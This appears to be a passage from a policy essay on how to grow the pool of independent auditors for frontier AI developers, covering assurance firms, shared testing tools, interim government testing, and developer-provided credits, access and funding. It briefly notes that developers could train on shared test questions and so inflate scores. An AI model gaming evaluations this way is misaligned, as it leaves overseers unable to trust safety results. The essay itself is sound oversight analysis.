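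Even if Congress acted quickly, the clearinghouse would have to hire staff, write standards and collect fees before it assigned any audits. It could therefore support a larger field of evaluators in the 2030s, perhaps somewhat earlier, but it can't help much with the first Illinois audits.

### Large assurance firms

Assurance firms, which check companies' accounts, security and internal controls, could help much sooner. Accenture is already one of Anthropic's three evaluators. Booz Allen, a large defense and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients, according to Curi.

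Desai (2026), chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, criticized the Accord in *Schellman CEO* for not defining who may audit a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The article discloses that Schellman sells AI audits, and the firm would benefit from a rule that favored accredited firms. The criticism is still correct. The dates that the companies agreed in December give no reason to prefer one kind of auditor over another.

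These firms seem well suited to the Illinois audits. Someone who checks whether a bank followed its own procedures could learn to check whether a developer followed its safety policy. They might need to learn technical concepts such as checkpoints, but the work wouldn't require them to invent a way to detect deception.

The risk evaluations are harder. Desai writes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know about governance and controls, and that neither background qualifies someone for all of the work. An assurance firm could hire SecureBio for the biology evaluations, and Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia, but this would give SecureBio's staff another customer without increasing the number of biologists.

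Accountants have found one way to add technical tests to their usual work. The professional body AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company now offer a product that combines SOC 2, a common examination of how well companies protect data, with a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This could grow fast because many firms already perform SOC 2 examinations. However, testing an agent against a fixed standard is much easier than finding out what a developer's training has rewarded.

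In the four-area example, handing every compliance audit to assurance firms would free about four specialists, a small gain compared with the 108 people the risk evaluations need. But under the Illinois law alone, assurance firms could do almost all the work, and the specialists could continue their present work.

Large firms may also have more to lose by upsetting a developer. Accenture sells advice on adopting AI, and its clients use the developers' models. If it also did substantial business with a developer it was evaluating, it would fail the AI Evaluator Forum's first condition. Desai describes a related case, in which a firm helps design a developer's controls and later reviews them. A rule against doing both jobs for the same company would prevent much of this problem, and a firm with many clients could afford to follow it.

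The newcomers may notice things that existing evaluators have neglected. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their responses vary. Syphard also has a commercial interest, but a second group of evaluators with different habits is useful when the first group is small and its members know one another.

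### Shared testing software

Evaluators could also save labor by building some tools together. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures and making them reproducible where feasible. If shared software for running tests and searching transcripts saved 30 person-days per evaluation, and evaluators ran 18 evaluations a year in each of four areas, it would save 2,160 person-days a year, or the work of about ten people. If five people built and maintained the software, it would save more labor than it required in the first year.

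Work on shared software for evaluators could start quickly, since it needs neither a law nor a developer's permission. Transluce's Docent already provides some of it. But evaluators would still have to choose the important questions, and the software won't help those waiting for a developer's internal documents.

Sharing the tests themselves is riskier than sharing the software that runs them. A developer that learned the questions could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and its good scores would then mean little to any evaluator that used the same set. A pilot at Google DeepMind suggests a partial solution. Google can't see the evaluator's prompts, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, and Google's researchers think this guarantee will matter most for cybersecurity tests and for government evaluators. If the approach works at other companies, several evaluators could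 share one expensive set of secret tests and use it for longer.

A common set of tests would also spread any mistakes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously difficult to construct evaluations that measure what assessors intend. If all evaluators use the same faulty test, their agreement looks like confirmation, whereas a different test may expose the problem. It seems best to share testing infrastructure widely but keep at least two independent sets of tests for the most serious risks.

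### Government testing in the meantime

US Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill that would let the government do some of the auditing while private auditing bodies grow. The government could build on existing agreements with developers. According to EY, the federal testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made voluntary agreements with several leading developers in May 2026 for access to models before release.

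Governments can build a testing team quickly. AISI took 18 months to pass 100 staff, while METR added about 15 people in nearly two years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that an early draft of the bill that became the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year and made it responsible for licensing private auditors. That sum would pay about 200 people at $503,000 each, the top of METR's advertised range for an evaluation job, although CAISI would also have had other expenses.

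States would find this harder because, as Irwin notes, they have smaller budgets. Yet the laws and serious proposals for continuing oversight have so far come from states. They could share one testing team, but I don't expect Illinois and Massachusetts, whose rules differ so much, to agree on one soon.

A government team still depends on what developers let it test. AISI was unable to verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed that the safeguards worked. AISI has more staff than any private evaluator discussed so far, so this looks like a problem of access or timing that hiring more people might not have solved.

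Temporary government testing could also become permanent unintentionally. If CAISI tested models for free, developers would have little reason to pay private evaluators, and CAISI would compete with those evaluators for the same specialists. A bill could reduce this risk by setting dates for private bodies to take over particular kinds of work. It could also let CAISI staff move with the work, so that the government would in effect train the first private auditors.

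Europe appointed a panel of 60 independent experts in June, according to Stan. Such a panel can include people who would not leave a university for a full-time testing job. But if each expert worked one day a week, the panel would equal only 12 full-time staff.

### Whether guaranteed demand creates supply

Chris Painter thinks clear rules would make the field grow quickly, and there is a good economic argument for this. An organization that knows it will have audits to do for the next five years can hire permanent staff and train people who aren't useful yet, which would be risky for one that depends on invitations.

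The numbers don't look impossible either. The field would need 79 more people to grow from METR's 29 technical staff to 108. About a thousand developer employees signed the open letter about the pace of AI, and 79 is about 8% of them. Other evaluators already employ some of the 79, so fewer would have to be hired. Still, persuading even 5% of the signers to change jobs would be remarkable for an audit law.

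The demand for audits also has to be credible. California's SB 1047, which included third-party audits, failed in 2024. Legislators dropped an audit requirement from the first draft of New York's RAISE Act before the governor signed it. Massachusetts could abandon its proposal within weeks, and Congress could override whatever the states pass. An evaluator would be unwise to hire dozens of people because of a bill that may not pass, and a researcher might hesitate to give up shares in Anthropic for a job that the next compromise could eliminate.

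A law that passes needs a delay before the audits begin, but not too long a one. The Accord's companies had less than a month's notice of their December deadline, so they can hire only people who are already available. If the total amount of auditing rises, it will be because auditors had spare time or came from other fields. Illinois allowed almost 18 months, about as long as AISI took to build its team. That seems long enough for a well-funded organization to recruit, though AISI had government backing and could start with a broad program instead of a full set of legally required audits.

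The strongest argument against relying on demand is that it may mostly add lax auditors. If a law requires an audit but sets few standards for its quality, developers can choose the auditor who asks for the least. Careful evaluators then lose work to firms that go through a checklist and issue a certificate. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow rapidly, but they warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise.

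Gujarat's pollution rules gave auditors plenty of customers but little reason to report accurately. So guaranteed demand probably creates a supply of auditors, but it doesn't make them honest or competent.

AI auditing is also difficult because nobody has settled what a good audit contains. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that people agree little on the key risks or how they might arise. Auditors who must finish a report every four months will prefer questions with clear answers, such as whether the company held a required meeting. Phasing in the requirement might avoid some of this. A state could start with one evaluation a year in one area of risk, publish what the evaluators learned about their methods, and then add areas as the number of qualified people increased. In the earlier example, this would take nine people in the first year instead of 108.

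Evaluators could also come from the developers themselves. In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, Curi reported. This would immediately bring in thousands of people with the right skills, which no other proposal can do. But each reviewer would be working for a competitor of the company under review, and some people thought the idea unlikely to succeed because the competition is so fierce. Lending individual employees to an outside evaluator for a year might keep some of the benefit, if they had no access to their employer's models or to the secrets of their employer's direct rivals. They would then mostly work on public models and build tests, which would still be useful.

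### What developers could supply along with access

Developers don't have to wait for any of these institutions. When they offer evaluators access, they could also offer some of what evaluators need to use it.

Credits are the easiest to supply, since developers produce them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face investigators had to ask repeatedly for higher rate limits, which OpenAI raised from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged three million tokens, as assumed earlier, one complete reading would take over an hour and a half at the first limit and ten minutes at the last. That difference would matter to people who are on site for only two days, especially if they wanted to try several ways of reading the material.

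A developer could set the higher limit before the evaluators arrive. It could also give each evaluator a year's credits in advance, for any research the evaluator chose, and promise not to withdraw them after a critical report. The promise would matter more as evaluators replaced some of their own labor with AI agents, because losing the credits would then be like losing staff.

Evaluators would make better use of their existing staff if they had advance notice of releases. Developers are unlikely to tell competitors their plans, but each could give its dates confidentially to a neutral scheduler, who would warn evaluators about busy months and ask whether any work could move. The scheduler wouldn't need to know anything about the models. Developers often change their plans, so the dates would sometimes be wrong, but even a rough calendar would help an evaluator decide when to start a long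 project of its own.

Evaluators also need help from the developer's staff. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because they can't get anything done. He argues that they mainly need access to people. If a developer's engineer spent 14 days answering questions during a 330-person-day evaluation and saved the evaluators a tenth of their time, the developer would give up 14 person-days and the evaluators would gain 33.

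This kind of help also creates a risk by bringing evaluators and employees closer together. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called working alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Chiodo worries that auditors who enjoy Friday drinks with employees will find it hard to criticize their friends. Rotating the evaluators would help, but each replacement would need time to learn the company's systems. Keeping the team in place and having someone who has never worked at the company review its conclusions would cost less.

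Developers could also make it easier for their own employees to become evaluators. Anthropic, for example, could offer to buy back shares at a fair price from anyone who left to join an evaluator, since its evaluators shouldn't hold its shares. A developer would have to spend money and would sometimes lose a very good researcher, so few companies may want to do this. But it is one of the few concessions that would add experienced people to the field within months.

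Finally, developers could pay into a pool that they don't control. At $503,000 each, 108 people would cost about $54 million a year in salaries. If each of the 72 evaluations used $400,000 worth of credits, as the Hugging Face investigation did, the credits would add another $29 million. Six companies splitting the total equally would each contribute about $14 million.

The contributions should probably depend on revenue, as the charges on American banks depend on their size. A charge of $14 million would be nearly 3% of revenue for a developer that earned only $500 million a year, but negligible for the largest companies. The companies would also need to commit for several years at a time, because an evaluator couldn't promise anyone a permanent job if members could withdraw all their money every year.
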